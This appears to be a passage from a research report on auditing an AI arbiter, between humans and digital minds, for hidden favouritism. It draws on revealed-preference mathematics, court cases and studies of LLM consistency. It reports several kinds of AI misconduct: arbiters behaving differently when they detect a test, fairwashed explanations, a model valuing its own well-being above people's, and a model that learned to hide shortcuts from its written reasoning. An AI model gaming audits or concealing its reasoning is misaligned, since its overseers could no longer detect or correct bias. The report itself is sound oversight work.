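The first of these findings has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief study in 2020 with a much larger sample and a published analysis plan. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Evaluators who considered themselves very objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. Of the 194 researchers who made forecasts, 184 had expected male evaluators to favour men.

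Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have learned what such studies are testing. Tierney and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since people who had taken part in a similar study were more likely to favour the woman. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that an arbiter's favouritism will run in the expected direction. Testing only for bias towards humans could miss an arbiter that overcorrects.

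The replication did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria first. A 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues re-analysed, separately supports that remedy. Participants read about research comparing day care with care at home. Those who had not committed to a standard of evidence rejected the methods of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This effect disappeared among participants who had said beforehand which research method they considered most valid.

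*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports similar behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions. People whose choices were influenced by sex or race justified them by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications.

The experiments closest to an arbiter's work involve moral principles. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. 87% said race was irrelevant, and the same percentage said nationality was irrelevant.

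They then gave 88 other students a variant of the trolley problem in which someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version the man pushed was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to take Tyrone for a black man and Chip for a white one. The students rated the act and general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

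Liberal students supported the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, more strongly when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second study gave 176 people a scenario about an overcrowded lifeboat, changed only the victim's name, and found the same pattern. When the researchers asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently about a man of another race, 92% said no.

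Conservatives did the same thing when the subject was war. In a study of 144 students during the early stages of the Iraq War, conservatives were more willing to accept civilian deaths for a greater good when Americans had killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqis had killed American civilians. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

These samples were small, and several key results only just reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After the failed replication of the police chief study, it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures. But the experiments describe a specific way favouritism can go unnoticed, and an auditor can check for it whether or not it is common in people.

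### Why the auditor should separate the two halves of a mirror pair

In the experiment most useful to an auditor, people looked consistent. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley problem, half starting with Tyrone and half with Chip. The students' two scores had a correlation of 0.98, and 24 students gave identical ratings both times. Every student said that race should play no part in such decisions.

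Yet the liberal students' answers depended on which version they saw first. On a scale where 0 is the average for all students, liberals who began with Tyrone scored −0.45 for him and −0.51 for Chip. Those who began with Chip scored 0.19 for both men. They apparently chose a principle to suit the first victim and then applied it to the second.

We would have found almost no bias if we had compared only each student's two answers. The bias appears when we compare students who started with different versions.

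The same could happen with an arbiter. If it sees case 1 and case 2 in one session, it can remember that it ruled for the worse-off side in the first and do so again in the second. The mirror pair then appears free of favouritism, although the arbiter might have ruled for the human in case 2 if that case had come first. The auditor should therefore present the two cases in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between them.

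This is easier with software than with people. A person can see a dilemma for the first time only once, so psychologists have to compare groups. An auditor can start two copies of the arbiter from the same state and give each copy one half of the pair. If the arbiter is supposed to follow its own earlier rulings, both copies should start with the same record of them.

Separate sessions matter even for an arbiter that strikes out a view whenever a ruling conflicts with it. Such an arbiter becomes consistent over time, but its first few rulings determine which view it ends up with. If a view based on need favours the human in the first case and the arbiter rules for her on that basis, it may decide many later disputes by need. The auditor can restart the arbiter with the mirror image of its first case and see which views survive, to test whether the parties' identities influenced that choice.

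### Counting the views that a record requires

An auditor could also count how many views the arbiter has used, much as Kalai and colleagues count the fewest rankings that explain a person's choices. They prove that a person who chooses from every menu that can be made from N options never needs more than N − 1 rankings to explain those choices. The proof takes an option b that the person did not choose from the full menu and, for each of the other N − 1 options, constructs a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chose something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the person chose b, at least one option was missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first explains the choice because b ranks highest among the options that remain.

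When the number of options, N, is large, nearly all possible patterns of choice need N − 1 rankings to explain them. The formula in the proof implies that with 20 options, fewer than 0.2% of patterns can be explained with fewer than 19. Choices that fit two or three rankings are therefore very unusual, and those rankings probably reflect something about how the person decides.

An auditor can't apply the bound directly, because N is the number of options and not the number of cases. Most disputes have two possible winners and never recur with the same parties. The auditor can instead count the fewest admissible views that between them support every ruling. For the six cases and the views W (welfare), N (need) and E (entitlement), the 64 possible records divide like this:

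| Fewest views needed | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 34 | 53% |
| 3 | 27 | 42% |

It takes all three views to explain the rulings of the arbiter that always rules for the human. W and N together leave case 3 unexplained, W and E leave case 5, and N and E leave case 2. But 42% of coin-flipping arbiters would also need all three views, so needing all three is hardly suspicious in itself.

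The count also doesn't depend on who benefits. Suppose an arbiter decides disputes over electricity by welfare, over computing time by entitlement, and over grants by need. Its record is DHHDHD, which needs three views, although each side wins one case in every mirror pair. A second arbiter follows W except in case 1, where it rules for the human. Its record, HHDHDH, needs only two views, so it scores better than the even-handed arbiter even though its one exception favours a human.

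Kalai and colleagues describe a person who behaves much like this second arbiter. He does the most moral thing he can unless he would have to give up too much, in which case he does what is best for himself. Two rankings are enough to explain all his choices.

Harmless habits can require many more rankings. If someone always takes the second-best option, perhaps to avoid seeming greedy, explaining their choices takes 7 rankings when there are 100 options. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale takes more than 40. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could explain this voter better as trying to balance two fixed, opposed considerations. A high count of rankings for an arbiter may likewise come from a compromise rule that the auditor hasn't thought of.

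Computing the number can be hard as well. In *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove that finding the fewest rankings is NP-complete when the auditor sees choices from an arbitrary collection of menus, so no fast method is known. Their proof relates the problem to one about groups in a network, which is like seating guests at as few tables as possible so that everyone at a table gets along with everyone else there. Each guest is a choice, each table is a ranking, and two guests get along if one ranking could explain both choices.

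The problem is easier when the record contains one choice from every possible menu (more than a million menus for 20 options), or when a single ranking explains every choice. An arbiter's record usually meets neither condition.

A published list of views makes the search much smaller. With three views, the auditor has only seven combinations to try. With 60 views, the auditor can't check every combination, but can find out whether any two views are enough by checking 1,770 pairs.

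### Which side the exceptions favour

To find favouritism, the auditor has to check who wins when the arbiter departs from a rule. Mirror pairs are the best place to start because the auditor doesn't need to know which view the arbiter follows. If no admissible view gives weight to being human, each side should win one case in every pair.

The table compares four arbiters. The mixture test uses equal stakes.

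| Arbiter | Record | Fewest views needed | Joint test | Mixture test | Pairs in which the human won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rules for the human | HHHHHH | 3 | Fail | Fail | 3 of 3 |
| Picks the view by type of resource | DHHDHD | 3 | Fail | Fail | 0 of 3 |
| Follows W except in case 1 | HHDHDH | 2 | Fail | Fail | 1 of 3 |
| Follows E throughout | HDHDDH | 1 | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 |

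The first three arbiters get the same verdicts on the joint and mixture tests. The mirror pairs distinguish the one that sorts disputes by resource from the two that favour humans.

An arbiter that makes random mistakes will sometimes rule for the same side twice without favouring it. The auditor can allow for this by counting how many of the uneven pairs each side won. Suppose an arbiter hears 20 pairs and splits 12 evenly. The human wins both cases in seven of the other eight pairs, and the digital mind wins both in one. If each side were equally likely to win each uneven pair, the probability that the human would win seven or more of the eight is 9/256, or 3.5%. If the auditor would have been just as concerned about a lean towards digital minds, this figure should be doubled to 7%.

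Some admissible sets allow limited partiality. If a view may count a human's gain for up to twice as much as a digital mind's, the human can legitimately win both case 5 and case 6, where the gains are 4 and 5. But no admitted view allows the human to win both cases in either of the other pairs. The auditor should therefore concentrate on pairs in which the gains differ by more than the permitted factor.

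Many real disputes have no mirror image in the record. In such cases, the auditor can find the view that fits the record best, list the rulings that depart from it, and check whom they benefit. Suppose view W fits a long record except for six rulings, and the human won all six. If each exception was equally likely to favour either side, the probability that all six would favour the human is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

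That calculation is valid only if the arbiter had equal opportunities to depart from W in both directions. A departure can favour the human only in a case that W awards to the digital mind. If W awards 80 of 100 cases to digital minds, six random departures will all favour humans about 25% of the time. Complete mirror pairs remove this problem, because W then awards the same number of cases to each side.

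The exceptions also have to be independent. If the arbiter misread one electricity tariff and the mistake affected six households, the auditor has found one exception, not six.

The probability needs a further correction if the auditor chose the view after seeing the rulings, because three views give three chances to find a lopsided set of exceptions. Multiplying the probability by three is a simple and rather strict correction, and gives 3/64, or 4.7%. If a lean in either direction would have counted, the figure becomes 6/64, or 9.4%, and six exceptions are no longer convincing. Seven in the same direction would bring it back to 4.7%. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the view using half of the record and count the exceptions in the other half, or ask the developer to name the view in advance.

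Picking the best-fitting view can also hide the bias that the auditor is looking for. If the admissible set includes views that favour humans, one of them will often fit a biased record best, and many of the biased decisions will no longer count as exceptions. The auditor should repeat the test using only views that treat the two sides alike, and publish both results.

Counting exceptions ignores how much well-being is lost in each. Suppose that three exceptions favour humans and deprive digital minds of 8 units of well-being each, while three others favour digital minds and deprive humans of 1 unit each. Each side is favoured equally often, but digital minds lose 24 units and humans lose 3, a difference of 21. If we keep these amounts and assign the directions at random, digital minds lose at least 21 units more than humans in 8 of the 64 possible arrangements, or 12.5%. The auditor would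 therefore have a pattern to investigate, but would need more cases to rule out chance.

Even a very lopsided set of exceptions doesn't prove that the arbiter decided first and found a reason later. The exceptions might share a relevant feature that is missing from the auditor's list, and that feature might be more common among humans. The developer should have a chance to name it. The auditor can then write new mirror pairs in which the digital mind has the feature instead, and check whether the arbiter favours the digital mind.

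### What US courts infer from changing reasons

American discrimination law deals with a similar problem, because an employer can nearly always give a lawful reason for rejecting someone. Courts call a stated reason a pretext if it hides the real one.

Francisco Santana, who was born in Mexico, had worked part-time in store security at a Sears in California for ten years. After moving to North Carolina as a Marine, he applied three times for the same job at a local Sears. The store interviewed him in October 1996 and offered him a job if he passed a drug test, which he did. It then hired a white woman who had no experience in store security.

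Sears's explanations changed over time. The store told Santana that it had hired someone else and couldn't afford another person. Sears told the federal agency investigating his complaint that there were no hours available. In 1999, the store manager testified that she had stopped the hiring because she mistook Santana for another security agent from California, who faced accusations of sexual harassment.

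The last explanation would have been lawful, even though the manager was wrong about Santana. But Judge Motz (2001), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Francisco Santana v. Sears Roebuck and Company*, wrote for a two-to-one majority that giving different reasons at different times is "in and of itself, probative of pretext". The appeals court held that a jury could find that Sears had discriminated, but did not make that finding itself, and sent the case back. Santana then settled with Sears, and the agency's suit ended in a consent decree in October 2001, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

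Judge Niemeyer, dissenting in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears Roebuck & Co*, thought the majority had mistaken clumsiness for discrimination. He saw no more evidence of bias over national origin than over age or sex. Auditors could make the same mistake, because an arbiter that changes its reasons may be muddled without favouring anyone, as with the arbiters that needed three views by chance.

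Unlike Sears, which gave several reasons for one decision, an arbiter that switches views gives one reason for each of many decisions. An auditor can check whether the arbiter also changes its reasons for a single ruling by asking it to explain that ruling several times in separate sessions. If it says in one session that the human won case 1 because of need, and in another because of entitlement, it may be that neither reason decided the case.

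The closer parallel is the US Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), which concerned a long series of decisions. The same prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers, a black man, six times for the murder of four people. In US criminal trials, each side may remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the defence shows signs of discrimination, the prosecutor must give reasons unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether they are genuine.

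Over the six trials, the prosecutor removed 41 of the 42 black potential jurors he could have removed. After the third trial, Mississippi's supreme court pointed out that each removal might look neutral by itself, and that a trial judge must also consider them "in toto". An auditor who moves from the case-by-case test to the joint test follows the same advice.

The Supreme Court also compared individual jurors. At the sixth trial, the prosecutor removed Carolyn Wright, who was black, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Three white candidates also knew many people involved in the case, but the prosecutor asked them no individual questions about those connections. This comparison is a rough mirror pair, because real candidates also differ in ways that an invented pair would not.

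The questioning itself was evidence, because the prosecutor asked five black candidates a total of 145 questions (about 29 each) and the 11 white jurors who served 12 (about one each). Someone who asks one group far more questions will find more reasons to reject its members, and every reason may be true. An auditor should therefore record how much an arbiter investigates each side, as well as what it concludes.

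The prosecutor accepted one black juror at the sixth trial. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the court's opinion, thought this might have been camouflage, a tactic the court had suspected in an earlier case from Texas. An arbiter could likewise rule for digital minds in a few unimportant disputes to hide a bias against them, which is another reason to weigh exceptions by how much was at stake.

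The court declined to say that any one of these facts would have been enough alone. In both cases, a suspicious pattern led judges to examine the stated reasons more closely, and it seems right to use a lopsided audit result the same way. An auditor can also rerun a dispute with the parties' places exchanged, whereas nobody could rerun the jury selection to see how Carolyn Wright would have been treated if she were white.

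### Favouritism that passes

An arbiter can favour humans without ever changing its view. Early disputes will probably involve resources that humans already hold, since humans currently own nearly everything. An arbiter that follows E will therefore rule for humans most of the time. In cases 1 and 3, for example, the human is the prior holder and wins under E, although the digital mind would gain more in both. This arbiter passes the joint test, splits every mirror pair evenly, and has no exceptions to count.

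Whether this is favouritism is debatable. Someone who sincerely believes in property rights would rule the same way, and would let a digital mind keep a resource it already held. But a developer could choose E precisely because digital minds rarely hold anything. The rulings would be identical, so an auditor could not use them to distinguish a sincere arbiter from a calculating one. The auditor can only report how often each side would have won the same cases under each admissible view. If humans would win 90% of the disputes under E and 30% under W, the public should at least know how much the choice of view affected the results.

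An arbiter that always rules for the human can also pass the joint test if the record is missing some cases. If the record contains only cases 1, 4 and 5, the arbiter passes because N supports all three rulings. W likewise supports the rulings in cases 2, 4 and 6, and E supports those in cases 1, 3 and 6. Anyone who can choose which disputes reach the arbiter, or which rulings reach the auditor, can use this to hide favouritism.

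A single missing case can stop a test from detecting favouritism. If case 2 never arises for the arbiter that follows W but rules for the human in case 1, its five rulings are H, D, H, D and H. They fail the joint test, since W conflicts with the ruling in case 1, N with the one in case 5 and E with the one in case 3. But an arbiter that gave all three views equal weight would have made the same rulings, so they pass the mixture test, and the developer can say that its arbiter was hedging.

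Case 2 would show that the biased arbiter doesn't apply the same weights in both cases. Equal weighting requires a ruling for the digital mind in Case 2, but the arbiter rules for the human. No other fixed weights fit both rulings.

### Explanations designed to look fair

The developer's claim about hedging resembles what Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, writing about machine learning in 2019, called "fairwashing": giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their method takes a complicated model that treats two groups unequally and searches many short lists of if-then rules for one that agrees with most of the model's decisions but scores better on a measure of fairness. The owner can then present that list as an explanation of how the model works.

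An arbiter can follow a moral view in most cases and still favour one side. Suppose it has ruled on 200 disputes between humans and digital minds, and under view W each side should have won 100. The developer announces that the arbiter follows W, which matches 190 of the rulings, or 95%. If the human won all ten of the other disputes, the arbiter followed W in all 100 cases that the human should have won, but in only 90 of the 100 that the digital mind should have won.

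Later work on detecting fairwashing relies on this kind of difference. In 2022 Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed comparing how closely an explanation matches the model's decisions within each group. A simple explanation of a complicated model always makes some mistakes, but in their experiments the mistakes differed much more between groups when someone had designed the explanation to look fair. They also argued that fairwashing is hard to rule out completely, because an honest explanation of an unfair model can produce differences too.

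For an arbiter, this is another version of the test of exceptions. An auditor should never accept an overall match rate as proof that the arbiter follows its stated view. The developer should report a separate match rate for the cases each side should win under that view, and the auditor should read the rulings that don't match.

### Choosing the view before the parties are known

The obvious remedy for an arbiter that picks a view to favour one party is to have it publish its view, or the weights it gives to different views, before it learns who is involved in a dispute. The 2005 hiring experiment and Ebersole's study both suggest that this works for people, though neither tested moral views.

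A promise to follow a published view is only useful if someone checks it. Hiding the parties' identities is a stronger safeguard. An independent clerk could reduce each dispute to the facts that the admissible views depend on, and call the two sides A and B. In both Case 1 and Case 2, the arbiter would then see only that A would gain 2, is worse off and already holds the electricity, while B would gain 10. It couldn't favour the human in both cases, except by chance, because it couldn't tell the cases apart.

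This solution has drawbacks. It gives much of the arbiter's discretion to the clerk, who could favour one side when estimating the gains. Real disputes are also hard to anonymize. A party that needs heating is probably human, and one that fears deletion probably isn't, so the clerk has to leave out details that might have mattered. And an arbiter that doesn't know who the parties are can't apply a view that gives humans limited priority. The clerk could apply such a view instead, by multiplying the human's gain by a published number before passing on the figures.

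Someone who commits to a view early can still choose the one that suits their side. A developer can predict that entitlement will favour whoever owns most things today, without knowing who the future parties will be. Someone else should therefore choose the view. A public lottery among the admissible views would work. An agreement between representatives of both sides would also work, although the side with more bargaining power might get its way.

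The auditor can fill gaps in the record by choosing some of the cases. The simplest method is to write the mirror image of each real dispute and give it to a fresh copy of the arbiter. After a ruling in case 1, the auditor would submit case 2 without waiting for it to arise. Some disputes have no natural mirror image, because a digital mind may have a backup and a human can't. The auditor then has to invent a digital mind without a backup, which makes the two cases easier to compare but less realistic.

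The number of pairs also matters because an arbiter may favour humans only occasionally. If it does so in one pair out of ten, 29 randomly chosen pairs give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If it does so in one pair out of 100, the auditor needs 299 pairs for the same chance. An arbiter that favours humans only in the most valuable disputes would be even harder to catch with a random sample, so the auditor should include many high-stakes pairs.

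Invented cases work only if the arbiter treats them like real ones, and it might not if it detects that it is being tested. The auditor can make detection less likely by formatting the invented cases like real disputes and mixing them with those disputes.

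## What tests on current AI models have found

Nobody appears to have published an audit that runs the joint test on an AI model's rulings between humans and digital minds. But researchers have measured many of the things such an audit depends on, including how steady models' moral preferences are and how well their stated reasons match their choices. Most of these studies tested older models, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but how those models failed can still help an auditor design the test.

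### Stable preferences of any kind

Seror's survey of language models uses mathematics similar to the joint test's. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5. Two of the statements were that it is acceptable to restrict people's autonomy if this makes society better off, and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits greatly. The models could give any answers in the first of 161 rounds. In each of the other 160, they had to pick from sets of five answers designed so that moving closer to a preferred answer on one statement usually meant moving further from the preferred answer on another.

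Two models, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, passed Seror's comparison with random records at the 1% level. Five more passed at the 5% level and another two at the 10% level. The other 30 did not pass at any of these levels. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been about 0.3%. So some of the models probably had fairly stable preferences, but they were far from perfectly consistent. On Afriat's index, where a record without contradictions scores 1, one of the seven scored only 0.333, although Seror thinks the limited choice of options lowered the scores.

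The test is based on the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), so a model passes if any stable utility function, reasonable or not, roughly explains its answers. A model whose ideal answer to every statement was 5 would strongly approve of taking people's data and restricting their autonomy. If it picked whatever came closest to that ideal in each round, it would pass as easily as a model with moderate views. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, passed at the 5% level even though it had answered 0 to every statement in the free round and its later choices fitted ideal answers between 2.2 and 2.8.

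To turn this into a joint test, an auditor would first have to publish a list of acceptable ideals and weights, then check whether any of them explains the choices.

### Contradictions without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for mistakes in cases where nobody knows the right answer by testing rules that any set of correct answers must satisfy. For example, a worse criminal record should never improve a suspect's chance of bail. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with clearly better or worse versions. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse.

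An auditor can do the same by strengthening one side's claim. Under W (welfare), N (need) and E (entitlement), a party that wins a case still wins if it would gain more from the resource and nothing else changes. If the arbiter rules for the human when she would gain 4 and against her when she would gain 6, it fails the joint test on those two rulings alone.

Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. Auditors should therefore search for weak points, but they should also sample cases at random, since only a random sample can show how common failures are.

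Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but serious contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer could train an arbiter to split mirror pairs evenly without making it consistent in other ways, so the auditor should keep some types of check secret.

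More recent studies apply similar checks to models that judge other models' output. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six large language models (LLMs) on about 350 safety prompts in six languages, again without agreed answers. It recommends correcting agreement scores for chance, which is especially important for an arbiter that usually favors one side. If an arbiter ruled for the human in a random 90% of cases, two runs would agree on 82% of cases, even though the facts influenced neither run.

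*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are far more common in individual documents than the overall averages suggest. Reliability depended more on what the models were judging than on which model was judging. An arbiter might similarly be consistent in disputes about electricity and erratic in disputes about votes, so the auditor should report results for each type of dispute.

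Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, came closest to testing whether a model can stick to a recognised moral view. They wrote several versions of the same moral questions from the standpoint of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and put them to three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They then translated the answers into formal logic and searched for contradictions between answers from the same standpoint. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the standpoint and the scenario.

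The highest figures are probably too high. The versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some apparent contradictions may have been sensible distinctions, and translating free text into logic can introduce errors. An audit of rulings avoids the translation because each ruling has only two possible values, but it still needs a published list of relevant features to tell contradictions from distinctions.

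### Order and timing

A model's verdict can depend on which option comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this for models that pick the better of two answers. The table shows some of its results on JudgeBench, one of two benchmarks in the study:

| Model | Agreement between repeated runs (1 = perfect) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
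| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |

Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it read the same file, but more than a third of them depended on the order of the file's contents. Repeating a case without rearranging it therefore doesn't show whether order affects the verdict.

If an arbiter favours whichever party the file names first, the order of names can distort the result of a mirror pair in two ways. If the auditor names the human first in both cases, the human wins both, and the auditor wrongly reports favouritism towards humans. If the auditor names the human first in case 1 and the digital mind first in case 2, each party wins once and the arbiter looks fair. The auditor should submit both cases in both orders, which makes four files per pair, and report separately any case in which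 the order changed the winner.

A model's answers can also change over time. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley problem 30% of the time, but only 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model. The study suggests that unseen changes in how OpenAI runs the model may explain such gaps. If an auditor submitted case 1 one week and case 2 the next, a change like this could look like favouritism or conceal it. The auditor should therefore submit both cases in a pair at the same time, in separate sessions.

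### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues proposed a way to measure what models value. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving a life or receiving money, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. The scores imply exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model values as much as another. According to *When AIs Develop Their Own Values*, a blog post about the results, GPT-4o would in effect trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American.

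An arbiter with such preferences might favour digital minds, but the exchange rates are less stable than they first seemed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on five models with 50 outcomes and varied the task the model was doing when it chose. In some versions it was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and in one it had no task.

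The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five versions was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none otherwise.

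A shift of that size could change an audit's result. Suppose an arbiter weighs gains equally when it reads a formal application, but multiplies the human's gain by 2.47 when it reads a chat message. In case 3, the human would gain 3 and the digital mind 6, and in case 4 these gains are reversed. Each side would win one case with formal applications, but the human would win both with chat messages, because her gain in case 3 would count as 7.41. An auditor who tested only formal applications would miss this extra weight. The test cases should come in every format that real parties use, and both halves of a mirror pair should have the same format.

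### From questionnaires to behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt audits that ask an arbiter about its values, which would take much less work than collecting hundreds of rulings. Zhou and Ackerman fitted preference rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back from the fitting.

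They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Other models, which could not see the promise, compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with those written for a low-ranked one.

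The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were capable of better writing, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. Entries were worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached.

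This is strong evidence that a model's answers can be consistent without motivating it, but weaker evidence about arbitration. A ruling is a choice between two outcomes, so it is more like the original questionnaire than like writing a good essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, published earlier in 2026, in which models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. Giving donation advice is fairly close to what an arbiter does.

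Games provide a closer comparison because models' choices in them affect someone else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to predict what they will do in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong for the model's own payoff. The size of the error for the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model. Questionnaires may therefore be least reliable where an arbiter has a stake in the result, for example if one party is a copy of the arbiter or both parties want computing time that the arbiter could use.

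An auditor can use a questionnaire to decide which disputes to examine closely, but should pass or fail the arbiter based on its rulings, using real rulings with real consequences where possible.

### Favouring AI-written text

Several studies compare models' treatment of humans and AIs more directly, though they concern writing, not disputes over resources. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models favour text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, found that the models have a common preference for AI-written text but no detectable extra preference for their own.

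Models can favor a passage because it is labeled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between a literary passage by an AI and one by a human. They picked the AI's passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% with correct labels, and 62.7% when the labels were swapped.

A digital mind will probably write its own submission, and the two findings suggest that an arbiter might favor the style but mark the party down for being digital. These effects could cancel out in one set of cases and not in another. The auditor can separate them by preparing four versions of a dispute, in which either a human or a digital mind submits either a human-written or an AI-written statement of the same facts. In real disputes, a clerk could rewrite both sides' submissions in the same style.

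### Stated reasons and actual rulings

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons that models give for their decisions. Its method, MoralLens, uses 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives or treating everyone equally. The researchers asked for the reasons before the decision in some runs and after it in others.

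Models' reasons matched their decisions better when they gave the reasons before deciding. For example, models that often cited the number of lives also tended to save the larger group, and this correlation was much stronger when the reasoning came first. Reasons given afterwards appealed more to good consequences, and may have been justifications for choices the model had made on other grounds. These are correlations across models, so they don't show that a particular reason produced a particular decision.

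Asking for reasons first also changed the decisions. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for models that decided first. Auditors can therefore learn little about an arbiter that normally rules first and explains later if they ask it for reasons first. The arbiter should use the same order in the audit as in its daily work, and reasoning first seems better for both.

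Samway and colleagues found that models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist reasons when they were not. The models may not have been switching views, because a single view could require an arbiter to save the larger group and to treat everyone alike when the groups are equal. An auditor who classified the reasons by moral theory would count two views, even though the rulings might fit one.

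The names are also unstable. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models and asked each for a yes-or-no verdict and the ethical framework behind it. The table shows how often each changed when he switched on the model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering:

| Model | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
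|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Even when Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode, the stated framework varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the verdict varied in at most 7. A model can therefore give different reasons for the same ruling without any sign of favouritism. Before treating changed reasons as a warning, an auditor should measure how often the arbiter changes them in disputes between two humans, where there is no digital party to favour or disfavour.

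The reasoning mode also matters for fairness. Madur included ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or criminal history. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. Ten scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but the auditor should at least test the arbiter in the mode it uses for real disputes.

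*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgements differ between languages even though the reasoning they give stays largely the same. If parties can file in several languages, the auditor should translate some disputes and check that the same party wins in each language.

A developer who tries to fix bad reasons by penalizing them in training may teach the model to stop stating them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

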